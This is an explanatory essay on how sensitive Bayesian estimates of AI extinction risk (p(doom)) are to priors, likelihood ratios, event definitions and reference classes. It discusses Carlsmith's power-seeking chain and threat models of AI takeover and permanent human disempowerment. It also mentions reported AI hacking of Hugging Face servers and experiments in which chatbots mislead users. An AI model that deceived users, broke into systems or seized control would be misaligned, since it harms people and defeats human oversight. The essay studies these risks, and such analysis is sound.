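# How sensitive Bayesian estimates of AI extinction risk are to their priors and likelihoods

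## Bayesian models of AI catastrophe and what sensitivity means

People who study advanced artificial intelligence often express their concern as the probability that AI will destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. This number is usually called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Some people who quote one are reporting a hunch. Others build it from parts with Bayesian methods, which treat a probability as a degree of belief and specify how that belief should change with new evidence. These methods don't specify the starting belief or how much weight each piece of evidence should get, so two careful people can apply them correctly and arrive at 1% and 50%. Sensitivity analysis examines which inputs produce a gap like that and how much each must change to do so.

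Gaps this large occur in practice. Liron Shapira, who runs a debate series on AI risk, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within our lifetimes at roughly 50%. He has also listed eleven claims, and a person must accept at least one of them to reject that outcome. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) assigns his own probabilities to the same list and adjusts the product. He published an estimate of 3.38% in 2025 and 17.42% a year later. Estimates vary at least as much among researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites answers from 1,321 researchers, and the middle 90% of those answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

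Such figures circulated mostly among specialists until September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted a resignation message on X that accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune two days later, reported that it had over 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that the timing may explain the reaction, since AI systems had recently hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The news site Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* adds that 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people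 outside compare it with the risk they would accept from an aircraft or a drug. The Canadian newspaper L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* asks how anyone can calculate such a probability.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The calculation is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' theorem then takes one line:

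posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior* is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis, here that an AI catastrophe will happen, before counting the evidence. The *likelihood* of the evidence is its probability if a given hypothesis is true. The *likelihood ratio*, also called the Bayes factor, is the likelihood of the evidence under catastrophe divided by its likelihood under no catastrophe. The *posterior* is the probability the person gives to the hypothesis after counting the evidence.

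Suppose someone starts with a 1% probability of catastrophe and then learns something ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of 10/109, or 9.2%. The size of the update depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so evidence that is very likely before a catastrophe has no effect if it is equally likely in a safe world. Disagreement about this ratio is enough to produce the gap between 1% and 50%. If two people share the 1% prior, and one judges the evidence uninformative (a ratio of 1) while the other judges the ratio to be 99, the first stays at 1% and the second arrives at 50%.

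### Updating models and chain models

Most published calculations take one of two forms. An *updating model* applies Bayes' theorem repeatedly, starting from a prior and multiplying the odds by one likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The modeler must supply the prior and, for each piece of evidence, either two likelihoods or their ratio. Each ratio has to reflect only what that piece adds to the evidence already counted. Otherwise, two reports of the same accident, entered separately, would move the odds twice for one fact.

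A *chain model* has no separate starting prior. Its builder breaks the catastrophe into steps that must all occur and multiplies their probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

If three steps have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, multiplying them gives 10%. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so a person judging the third step has to assume that the first two have already happened. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The first of its six steps is that it will be feasible to build AI systems that plan, strategise and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. The last two are that nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered by 2070 and that this would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith's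 probabilities multiplied to about 5% in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised the estimate to more than 10%.

In a chain model, evidence changes the probabilities of the steps. A new result on how hard it is to control AI systems, for example, changes the probability of one step and therefore the product. Some forecasters mix the two forms, as Robins did in 2025 when he multiplied out a chain and then scaled the result down by several "Bayes factors".

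### Why the inputs are judgements

Textbooks usually introduce Bayes' theorem with examples from medicine, where the inputs come from counting. Researchers give a test to patients whose diagnosis they have confirmed by other means and record how often it comes back positive. If it is positive for 90% of the sick and 9% of the healthy, the likelihood ratio is 10. The prior is the share of the population with the disease. If that share is 1%, a positive result means a 9.2% chance of illness. The calculation is the same as before, but here a second team can repeat the count and correct the first team's figures.

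Nobody can measure how often a given warning sign precedes human extinction, because there is no sample of civilisations in which some met an AI catastrophe and others did not. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, makes the point about an idealised reasoner with unlimited computing power. Such a reasoner could weigh every computable hypothesis that fits the observations so far and work out the consequences of its prior exactly, but it would still lack the data to discriminate between the hypotheses.

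Carlsmith gives grounds for thinking that a serious but contained AI accident is more probable in a world that will avoid catastrophe, and also for thinking the reverse. Frightening failures can lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as high-profile nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in some countries. They may also fail to prompt an effective response. Scientists calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and decades of scientific consensus have not solved climate change. A reader who finds the nuclear comparison apt will put the likelihood ratio of a contained accident below 1, one who prefers the climate comparison may put it above 1, and there is no record of past cases to settle the disagreement.

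The same applies to the steps of a chain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses illustrative values for the steps of its four-step chain and reports no known attempt to elicit expert estimates for them. Carlsmith calls his overall figure subjective and "highly-unstable", but he gives numbers because, he argues, a phrase such as "significant risk" gives a critic less to disagree with. His defence doesn't depend on whether a one-off event has a probability, which remains disputed.

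One partial remedy is to forecast smaller, observable harms. Harford describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting accuracy, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused losses from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. The forecasts of smaller losses can be checked against events, but it takes another judgement to decide how much a good record on those should raise confidence in the forecasts of larger ones.

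### Which event, and by when

The estimated probability of an AI catastrophe depends on how the event is defined, as well as on the prior. *Extinction* means that no humans remain. *Existential catastrophe* also includes any equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) considers only extinction. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, counts any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation, which can include futures where people live on under AI systems they cannot remove. Someone who gives existential catastrophe a 20% probability, and expects extinction in a quarter of those cases, can truthfully report the risk as either 20% or 5%, depending on the definition.

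Public lists of p(doom) figures tend to obscure the distinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people mean extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. The same article lists estimates from several well-known people together, although Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% refers to extinction and the 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was for things going "really, really badly".

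*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how much a question's wording can change the answers from a single pool of respondents. In the May and June 2026 wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The institute also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of over a tenth of the world's population within five years, and requested separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

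| Median expert's probability of the larger catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median ranges from 0.08% to 62% depending on the event, date and scenario, and neither of the two events is extinction. The assumed pace of progress has the largest relative effect at the earliest date, changing the 2030 figure by a factor of about twelve and the later ones by a factor of five (calculated).

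Deadlines can also change when an estimate is restated. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years from September 2026, about 4.3 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, so the restatement more than doubles the risk for that period. Hubinger's figure and Carlsmith's revised one are both "more than 10%", but Hubinger's covers extinction within ten years and Carlsmith's covers disempowerment at any time up to 2070, so a person could accept one and reject the other. Hubinger's estimate is easier to compare with that of Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who puts the chance that humans won't be around in ten years at more than 50%, according to Business Today's *'AI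 could end humanity in...'*.

Forecasts also depend on the conditions attached to them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that Ord's widely repeated 10% estimate for existential catastrophe from AI this century already accounts for serious efforts to prevent one. Without those efforts, the figure would probably be far higher. Hubinger also attached a condition to his forecast after the September uproar. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he considers the risk from present models low and is concerned about superintelligence that emerges once AI systems improve themselves.

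### Kinds of sensitivity analysis

Once the event is defined, an analyst can test how much the estimate changes with its inputs. *One-at-a-time* analysis changes a single input and holds the rest fixed. In the earlier example, with a 1% prior and a likelihood ratio of 10, doubling the prior raises the posterior from 9.2% to 16.9%, and doubling the ratio instead raises it to 16.8%. *Joint* analysis changes several inputs together. Doubling both gives 29.0%, whereas adding the two separate increases to the original 9.2% would give only 24.6%. Because the inputs multiply, errors in the same direction compound, and an analyst who tests the inputs one at a time will understate the range. Carlsmith tried a rough joint analysis, using a model that sampled a value for each of his premises between a high and a low bound.

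The level of an estimate can be sensitive to a model's assumptions while other results stay fairly steady. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) is a useful comparison because it also addresses a question with no known answers to check against. It estimates whether particular AI systems are conscious by updating a prior on a set of indicators. The posteriors depended heavily on the prior, but the ranking of the systems and the direction in which the evidence moved the probability generally did not. The exception shows that a single percentage does not fully describe a prior. Two of the priors averaged 50% and differed only in how tightly they were concentrated around that value, yet the same evidence counted for consciousness in large language models under the looser prior and against it under the tighter one.

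All of this concerns *parameter uncertainty*, which is doubt about the numbers put into a model. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about which steps, links and routes the model should contain. Carlsmith acknowledges that the product of his six probabilities is a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he considers, because some routes to it bypass his premises. For instance, a developer might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that his second step requires. That route adds nothing to the estimate, however widely an analyst varies the six probabilities, because the model leaves it out.

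A model's structure can affect its estimate more than its parameter values do. Between Robins's two publications, the product of the probabilities in his chain rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%, but his final estimate rose fivefold. He attributes most of that fivefold rise to a change in how he adjusted the product afterwards.

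## How far small changes in the inputs move the result

Robins changed several things between his two estimates, which makes it hard to tell how much any one input mattered. An updating model is easier to take apart, because it only multiplies the prior odds by each likelihood ratio in turn. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a piece of evidence with a given ratio always adds the same amount to the log odds. It doesn't always add the same amount to the probability. For a posterior probability p, the log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). The derivative of that expression with respect to p is 1/(p(1 − p)), and its reciprocal is the slope of p against the log of any one ratio:

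slope = p(1 − p)

The posterior is most sensitive to its inputs at 50%, where its slope against the natural log of the odds is 0.25. The slope shrinks towards zero as the posterior approaches 0% or 100%. Raising one likelihood ratio by 10% lifts a posterior of 50% by 2.4 percentage points, a posterior of 10% by 0.9 points and a posterior of 1% by 0.1 points (calculated).

Proportional changes, unlike absolute ones, are larger when the starting probability is low. Doubling a likelihood ratio raises a posterior of 50% to 67%, an increase of a third, but it raises a posterior of 1% to almost 2%. That second change looks negligible on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%, but it almost doubles the expected number of deaths.

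The next table gives the posterior calculated for a range of priors and total likelihood ratios. Each total is the product of the separate ratios.

| Prior | Total ratio 1/10 | Total ratio 10 | Total ratio 100 | Total ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.2% | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 34.5% | 84.0% | 98.1% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 71.4% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
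| 50% | 9.1% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

If two people agree on a total likelihood ratio of 100 but hold priors of 0.1% and 20%, they end up at 9% and 96%. If they share a 1% prior but use ratios of 10 and 1,000, they end up almost as far apart, at 9% and 91%. Different inputs can also produce the same result. A posterior of 50% can come from a prior of 1% with a ratio of about 100, or from a prior of 0.1% with a ratio of about 1,000. Readers who see only the posterior therefore can't tell how much of it comes from the prior and how much from the evidence.

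### Ten pieces of weak evidence

A total ratio of 100 sounds like overwhelming evidence, but a list of weak items can produce it. Suppose a forecaster starts from a 1% prior and considers ten independent pieces of evidence, each of which favours catastrophe by the same ratio. The example is invented and the results are simple arithmetic:

| Ratio for each of the ten items | Total ratio | Posterior |
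|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 5.9% |
| 1.5 | 57.7 | 36.8% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 91.2% |

None of these items is strong evidence alone. A ratio of 1.5 means, for example, that the forecaster would have given the evidence a 60% chance of appearing before a catastrophe and a 40% chance otherwise. If the 60% were 56% for every item and the 40% stayed the same, the posterior would be 22.6%. If it were 64%, the posterior would be 52.6%, more than twice as high. I doubt many people can tell by introspection whether they believe 56% or 64%.

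Now suppose each ratio of 1.5 could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, so that one standard deviation either way runs from 1.0 to 2.25. If the ten errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the summed log ratios is √10, or about 3.2, times that of a single one. The total ratio is then uncertain by a factor of 3.6, and the posterior runs from about 14% to 68%.

If the ten errors are fully shared, they don't cancel out. At the low end, every likelihood ratio is 1.0 and the posterior stays at 1%. At the high end, every ratio is 2.25 and the posterior is 97%. The central estimate is 36.8% whether the errors are shared or independent, so a reader who sees only that number can't tell how wide the range is.

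When one person supplies all ten ratios, some correlation between the errors is hard to avoid. A forecaster who is too easily persuaded by stories of machine deception will probably overrate several items at once. Even a correlation of 0.2 between the errors widens the range from 14–68% to 6–83% (calculated). Anyone who simulates a model by drawing each input separately at random is setting that correlation to zero.

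### Counting one fact several times

The evidence can be dependent even if the forecaster judges every item perfectly. Multiplying ten separate ratios is correct only if the items are independent of one another both in worlds that end in catastrophe and in worlds that don't. Without that assumption, writing C for catastrophe and E1, E2, E3 for the pieces of evidence, the total ratio is:

P(E1 | C) / P(E1 | not C) × P(E2 | C, E1) / P(E2 | not C, E1) × P(E3 | C, E1, E2) / P(E3 | not C, E1, E2) × …

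Each likelihood is now conditional on the evidence already counted. Suppose all ten items in the example reflect one underlying fact. Once the forecaster has counted the first item, the other nine are equally likely in a safe world and a doomed one, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The total ratio falls from 57.7 to 1.5, and the posterior falls from 36.8% to 1.5%.

Most real cases fall between the two. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* gives the example of two newspapers that rely on the same wire report. The second newspaper adds a little evidence, but less than an independent investigation would. If the first of the ten items keeps its ratio of 1.5 and each later one has a ratio of only 1.1, the posterior is 3.4% (calculated).

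Pieces of evidence about AI are often not independent. Ten experiments in which a chatbot misleads its users may involve closely related models, and ten experts who warn of extinction may have learned the argument from the same few books. To weigh the tenth warning correctly, a forecaster has to judge how likely it was in a safe world where the other nine had already appeared. This is harder than rating each warning alone, and a forecaster who lists Bayes factors separately can easily skip it.

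Grouping related evidence reduces the problem. In an example from the Digital Consciousness Model, a system takes 20 tests of grammar and only two of meaning. If every test fed directly into an estimate of linguistic ability, the grammar tests would dominate because there are more of them. The model instead uses each set of tests to estimate one intermediate property, which then counts as a single piece of evidence. It still assumes independence within each group, with an acknowledged risk of double counting.

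### What one-at-a-time tests miss

Dependence is easier to represent in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect variables and each variable has a table of probabilities conditional on the variables that point to it. An updating model with independent evidence is a simple network, with one arrow running from catastrophe to each item. Researchers have worked out how the output of any such network responds to a change in a single probability x in one of its tables:

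output = (αx + β) / (γx + δ)

The four Greek letters are constants that depend on the rest of the network. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (Kjærulff and van der Gaag, 2013) proves the formula and credits it to Castillo and colleagues. *Exploiting Evidence-dependent Sensitivity Bounds* (2012) explains that the graph is either a straight line or part of a hyperbola, and that three constants determine it. Coupé and van der Gaag showed that an analyst can therefore recover the whole curve by running the network three times. The curve never switches between rising and falling, so the highest and lowest outputs occur at the two ends of an input's plausible range.

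A curve that plots the result against one input can be much steeper in some places than in others. Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, use a small network about a building in which somebody sees smoke but nobody reports an evacuation. The probability of a fire depends on how often smoke appears without one. It is 50% if that happens about 0.3% of the time and 25% if it happens 1% of the time. Their formula gives 3% if it happens 10% of the time and 0.6% if it happens half the time (calculated). *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (2013) calls the bend in such a curve its shoulder. Here the shoulder is where smoke appears without fire about 5% of the time. Below that rate, a small change in the rate moves the probability of a fire by more percentage points than the rate itself changes.

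In an AI estimate, the counterpart of smoke without fire is a warning sign that appears in a world that avoids catastrophe. If a forecaster thinks the sign would almost never appear in such a world, small changes in that probability move the result a lot, so the forecaster needs to know whether "almost never" means 1% or 0.3%. The exact figure matters much less if the forecaster thinks the sign would appear between a third and a half of the time.

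Chan and Darwiche also prove a limit that holds for every network. The slope of an output y against a single input x, where x belongs to a variable with two values, is at most:

y(1 − y) / (x(1 − x))

The limit on the slope is a fraction whose numerator is the p(1 − p) of the updating model. It is largest when the input is close to 0% or 100% and the output is not, as when a tiny prior leads to a posterior in the middle of the scale. In the ten-item example with ratios of 1.5, the slope against the prior reaches its limit of 23.5, and raising the prior from 1% to 1.1% raises the posterior from 36.8% to 39.1%. In another version of the building example, people report an evacuation but there is no smoke. Given this evidence, the probability that somebody tampered with the alarm is 50%. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 2% to 3.6% raises that figure to 65%, but no change to the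 probabilities for the fire, the smoke or the alarm can raise it that far.

Under their limit, even a large change to one input cannot change the odds of the output by a larger factor than it changes the odds of the input. Estimates of 1% and 50%, for example, differ in odds by a factor of 99. If two forecasters reach those estimates using the same network and disagree about only one input, their odds for that input must differ by at least that factor, as they do at 9% and 91%. A disagreement that large would be easy to find. If they disagree about ten inputs, the limit allows the same gap when each disagreement is only about 50% against 61% (calculated).

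Testing one input at a time will miss how far the result moves when several inputs change together. In the ten-item example, moving any one ratio between 1.0 and 2.25 moves the posterior between 28% and 47%. An analyst who saw this moderate range in all ten tests might reasonably call the estimate robust, but moving the ten ratios together takes it from 1% to 97%. The tests miss this because the formula for several inputs contains products of the inputs in every combination. Kjærulff and van der Gaag note that its numerator and denominator can each have up to 2^n constants for n inputs. Ten inputs can require 1,024 constants in each, and a test of one input cannot separate these terms.

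It may be more useful to ask which set of small revisions would overturn a conclusion. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012) describes a method for finding the combination of changes that produces a required output while changing the original probabilities as little as possible. The ten-item example needs no special software. To bring the posterior down from 36.8% to 5%, a critic who disputes only one item has to lower its likelihood ratio from 1.5 to 0.14, which turns evidence for catastrophe into strong evidence against it. A critic who thinks the forecaster slightly overrated every item only has to lower each ratio to 1.18.

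### Why medical networks tolerate bad numbers

Experiments on medical diagnosis seem to contradict this. In *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) added random noise to the probabilities in three networks for liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 variables. They applied the noise to the log odds at three levels, with standard deviations equivalent to multiplying or dividing the odds by 10, 100 and 1,000, and measured the average probability that each network gave to the correct diagnosis. Across 291,200 runs, even large errors generally lowered that probability only modestly, though it fell sharply at the highest noise level when the noise was in the disease priors or in the chance of a symptom without a listed disease.

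Part of the explanation is that the measure is an average. Suppose patients with certain symptoms have a 70% chance of a disease. One system always reports 70%, and another reports 100% half the time and 40% the other half. Both get the same average score, because the second system's errors balance out over many patients. Kjærulff and van der Gaag object that inaccurate inputs affect how much the answers vary, which the average hides, and they cite a study by Coupé and colleagues that found high sensitivity with data from real patients. Their objection is stronger for AI catastrophe, because there will be no series of similar cases over which a forecaster's errors could balance out.

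Henrion and colleagues also note that the correct diagnoses often had probabilities near 0% or 100%, where p(1 − p) is small and changes in the inputs therefore move the probability less. With all the test results available, including biopsies, the uncorrupted networks gave the true diagnosis an average probability of 97.8%. Such changes would also move an estimate of catastrophe far below 1% by few percentage points, but they could move an estimate of 30% by many more.

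Two other features of the design made a finding of robustness more likely. The researchers drew the noise for each probability independently, as in the 14–68% case of the ten-item example rather than the 1–97% case. They also generated the test patients from the full version of the same medical network, using its standard probabilities, so the basic links between diseases and symptoms were guaranteed to be correct, which nobody can assume for a model of AI catastrophe.

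### Near-certainty from assigned likelihoods

A published calculation shows how quickly assigned likelihood ratios can accumulate. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) aims to measure objectively how close researchers are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence in all areas. It does not estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The paper divides intelligence into nine abilities, including learning, creativity, problem-solving and initiative, and gives each a starting probability of 50%. It then updates these probabilities using evidence from seven programs, including the chess computer Deep Blue, the quiz-show winner Watson, the poker program Libratus and the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

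The authors chose the likelihoods themselves. By the last program, problem-solving has reached 99.9997%, and learning, creativity and three other abilities are all above 92%. Initiative and the ability to overcome apparent contradictions stay at 50%, because they found no relevant evidence for either. The paper presents the average of the nine figures, 83%, as the probability that AGI will be achieved, without giving a date.

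The problem-solving figure implies that six programs raised the odds by an average factor of about eight each (calculated). With ratios that large, the prior hardly matters, since starting from 1% instead of 50% would still give 99.97%. The result does depend on treating the programs as independent, but AlphaZero grew out of AlphaGo and most of the six are game-playing systems. If all six showed only that computers can master well-defined problems, the factor of eight would apply just once. The choice of prior would then matter, with a 50% prior giving a posterior of 89% and a 1% prior giving about 7%.

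The 83% also depends on averaging the probabilities for the nine abilities. If AGI requires all nine and they are independent, their probabilities should be multiplied, as Carlsmith does with the steps of his argument, and the product is 14% (calculated). The two abilities without evidence account for much of the difference, since each halves the product.

### What survives a change of prior

The team that built the Digital Consciousness Model, mostly from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, took more care over these problems and reported how their results changed with the inputs. The model contains 13 *stances*, which are theories or informal views about what indicates consciousness. Each stance assigns weights to some of 20 general features, such as attention and self-modelling, and the model infers those features from 206 specific indicators. Sixteen experts rated the indicators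 for large language models from 2024, and six of them completed the full survey. Two experts rated chickens, and the team supplied the answers for humans and for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* starts every system at a prior of one in six. With the stances weighted by how plausible 13 consciousness experts found them, the median posteriors were 85% for humans, 49% for chickens, 8% for the language models and 0.6% for ELIZA. The paper warns against reading these as the actual chances of consciousness. It also reports approximate likelihood ratios, which readers can combine with their own priors. The table below does this for three of the systems (calculated).

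| System | Reported ratio | Prior 10% | Prior 16.7% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28.33 | 75.9% | 85.0% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| Chickens | 4.6 | 33.8% | 47.9% | 82.1% | 97.6% |
| 2024 language models | 0.43 | 4.6% | 7.9% | 30.1% | 79.5% |

The full model represents the prior as a distribution, so its own figures differ slightly; for example, it gives humans a posterior of 95% from a 50% prior. The language models' posterior rises from under 5% to almost 80% as the prior increases, but it stays below the prior in every column, and the order of the three systems never changes.

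These results are stable because the likelihood ratios are fixed. A fixed ratio below 1 lowers any prior, and systems with the same prior always rank in the order of their ratios. The ranking can reverse if the priors differ. For example, a 90% prior for language models and a 10% prior for chickens give posteriors of 79.5% and 33.8%, which puts language models well ahead. The stability also doesn't show that the ratios are right, because invented ratios would give equally stable results.

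The likelihood ratios vary greatly between stances. With the same prior and survey answers, the median posterior for the language models is 57% under the stance in which cognitive complexity is the mark of consciousness and 2% under the one based on analogies with living organisms. These posteriors imply likelihood ratios of about 6.6 and 0.1 (calculated), so the same evidence raises the probability of consciousness under the first stance and lowers it under the second.

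The result also depends on how words are converted into numbers. The builders rated the strength of each link on a nine-point scale and assigned basic ratios of 1.5 to weak support, 3 to moderate, 8 to strong and 50 to overwhelming, before further adjustments. When they merged the nine categories into five and reran 11 of the stances, the overall pattern and the ordering of the systems stayed similar, but some of the large updates shrank. Under *global workspace theory*, which ties consciousness to a central store that broadcasts information to the rest of the mind, the figure for humans fell from about 80% to about 40%. The implied likelihood ratio fell sixfold, from 20 to 3.3 (calculated), even though the experts' answers hadn't changed.

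## Priors taken from history and reference classes

The priors in the examples so far were assumed. A forecaster who wants to justify a prior usually looks for a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. If four of 200 comparable cases ended in disaster, the prior is 2%. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who studied how organisations make decisions, argued in 1993 that this "outside view" is much more likely to be realistic than reasoning from the details of a case, if people apply both with equal skill.

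Superhuman AI has no precedent, so a forecaster first has to decide what its arrival resembles. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, considers dozens of possible reference classes, from the spread of early humans to car recalls. He uses them to estimate both the chance that superhuman AGI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's present resources that it would control. His priors for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

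### What counts as a similar case

Some of the highest priors come from comparing AGI to a newly arrived intelligent species. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived, which suggests a prior of 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have caused no extinctions. The same fossil evidence therefore gives a prior of 6.25% when averaged over all eight great apes, and 0.11% when averaged over some 450 species of primate.

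There are arguments for both the narrow and the wide class. Carlsmith observed that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled whether mice survive, which suggests that superior intelligence alone does not give one species that power over another. But humans, the one species that did cause mass extinctions, are also the most intelligent, and superhuman AGI would be more intelligent still. The speed of arrival may matter too. Humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they appeared suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia.

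Freitas-Groff averages these figures with others, including one for the effect of invasive mammals on island birds. He considered adding a figure for human groups displaced by stronger ones, based on a projection that 90% of minority languages will disappear, but left it out because much of that loss reflects assimilation.

The table below gives his weighted average for each class over the first fifty years of AGI. The last column shows the calculated posterior if a forecaster then finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10.

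| Reference class | What it counts | Average prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | Estimated risks from asteroids, biological attacks, nuclear war and others | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| AI systems to date | Harmful incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | 19% |
| Past inventions | Extinctions after threatening inventions (none so far) | 3.9% | 29% |
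| Newly capable species | Extinctions of other species | 6.7% | 42% |

The classes are not equally credible. No statistical distribution that Freitas-Groff tried fitted the data on AI incidents, and he calls the extrapolation tenuous. He gives the most weight to the species class and the next most to known threats. With these weights, the arithmetic mean across the classes is about 4% and the geometric mean is 0.03%, so the choice of aggregation rule changes the prior by a factor of more than 100. Tiny entries, such as the chance of about two in ten billion of dying from recalled meat, lower a geometric mean much more than an arithmetic one.

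Freitas-Groff's priors for AGI control of current human resources are higher, from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. He bases them on the shares of land that humans use, work that machines could automate, and wealth that governments and companies hold. Such control need not be a catastrophe. One prior comes from the 44% of US economic output that government spends, and he notes that people yield resources to governments more willingly than they might to an AI. He expects the probability of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to fall between the extinction and control ranges.

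### Risk per year and risk per event

Base rates also come in different units, such as risk per event and risk per year. Freitas-Groff puts the chance that a wartime biological attack would kill all eight billion people at about 1 in 11,500. He counts six wartime biological attacks in 200 years, which makes the annual risk about 1 in 383,000. A forecaster who sees the arrival of AGI as a single dangerous event would use the per-attack figure, and one who sees it as a continuing possibility would use the annual figure. Freitas-Groff therefore keeps three sets of estimates, for ten years, fifty years and the whole lifetime of the invention. Their arithmetic means for extinction are 1.0%, 3.8% and 5.0%.

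The species class also has to be adjusted for time, because humans took thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna. If AGI acts at the speed of a biological species, the expected toll in its first decade is close to zero. Freitas-Groff also considers measuring time by computation. He gives AGI about a 25% chance of performing, within ten years, as many computations as humans had performed by the time of the megafauna extinctions. On this measure, the 50% prior becomes 12% for the first decade (calculated) and stays at 50% for the first fifty years.

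### Laplace's rule of succession

Past inventions pose a different difficulty. None has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero, and no evidence could ever raise a prior of zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* avoids this by first treating every possible rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, its probability in the next trial is:

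(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If an event has not occurred in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next one. Freitas-Groff instead uses the Jeffreys prior, which puts more initial weight near 0% and 100% and gives 1/(2n + 2), or roughly half as much. The choice of n affects the result more than this choice of formula. He counts inventions for which he could construct a story of extinction. Working backward from his results gives counts between about 7 and 81, depending on the definition. The prior is 6.3% with the smallest count and 0.6% with the largest.

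Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of natural human extinction. Nature has not caused human extinction in the past 100 centuries, so the rule gives a probability of 1/102, or about 1%, for the next century. They offer this as an upper bound, in support of their claim that human activity would almost certainly be the cause of any human extinction this century.

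They call this use of the rule "naive" without explaining the word, but there are good reasons to call it that. The calculation ignores everything astronomers and geologists know about particular hazards, and it starts from an even chance of extinction in every century. The result also depends on how many past centuries are counted. Humans have existed for at least 2,000 centuries, and with that number the rule gives 0.05%. The rule isn't useful for AI, because none of those centuries contained superhuman AI. With zero trials, it returns its starting value of 50%.

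Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoid choosing a prior by reporting only likelihoods. If the annual extinction rate is μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). A rate of 1 in 87,000 makes humanity's 200,000 years of survival ten times less likely than a rate near zero would, and a rate of 1 in 14,000 makes it a million times less likely. These rates correspond to about 0.1% and 0.7% per century (calculated). Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the 1 in 87,000 bound to 1 in 870,000. The bounds cover only risks that have stayed constant or declined, which excludes nuclear weapons and AI.

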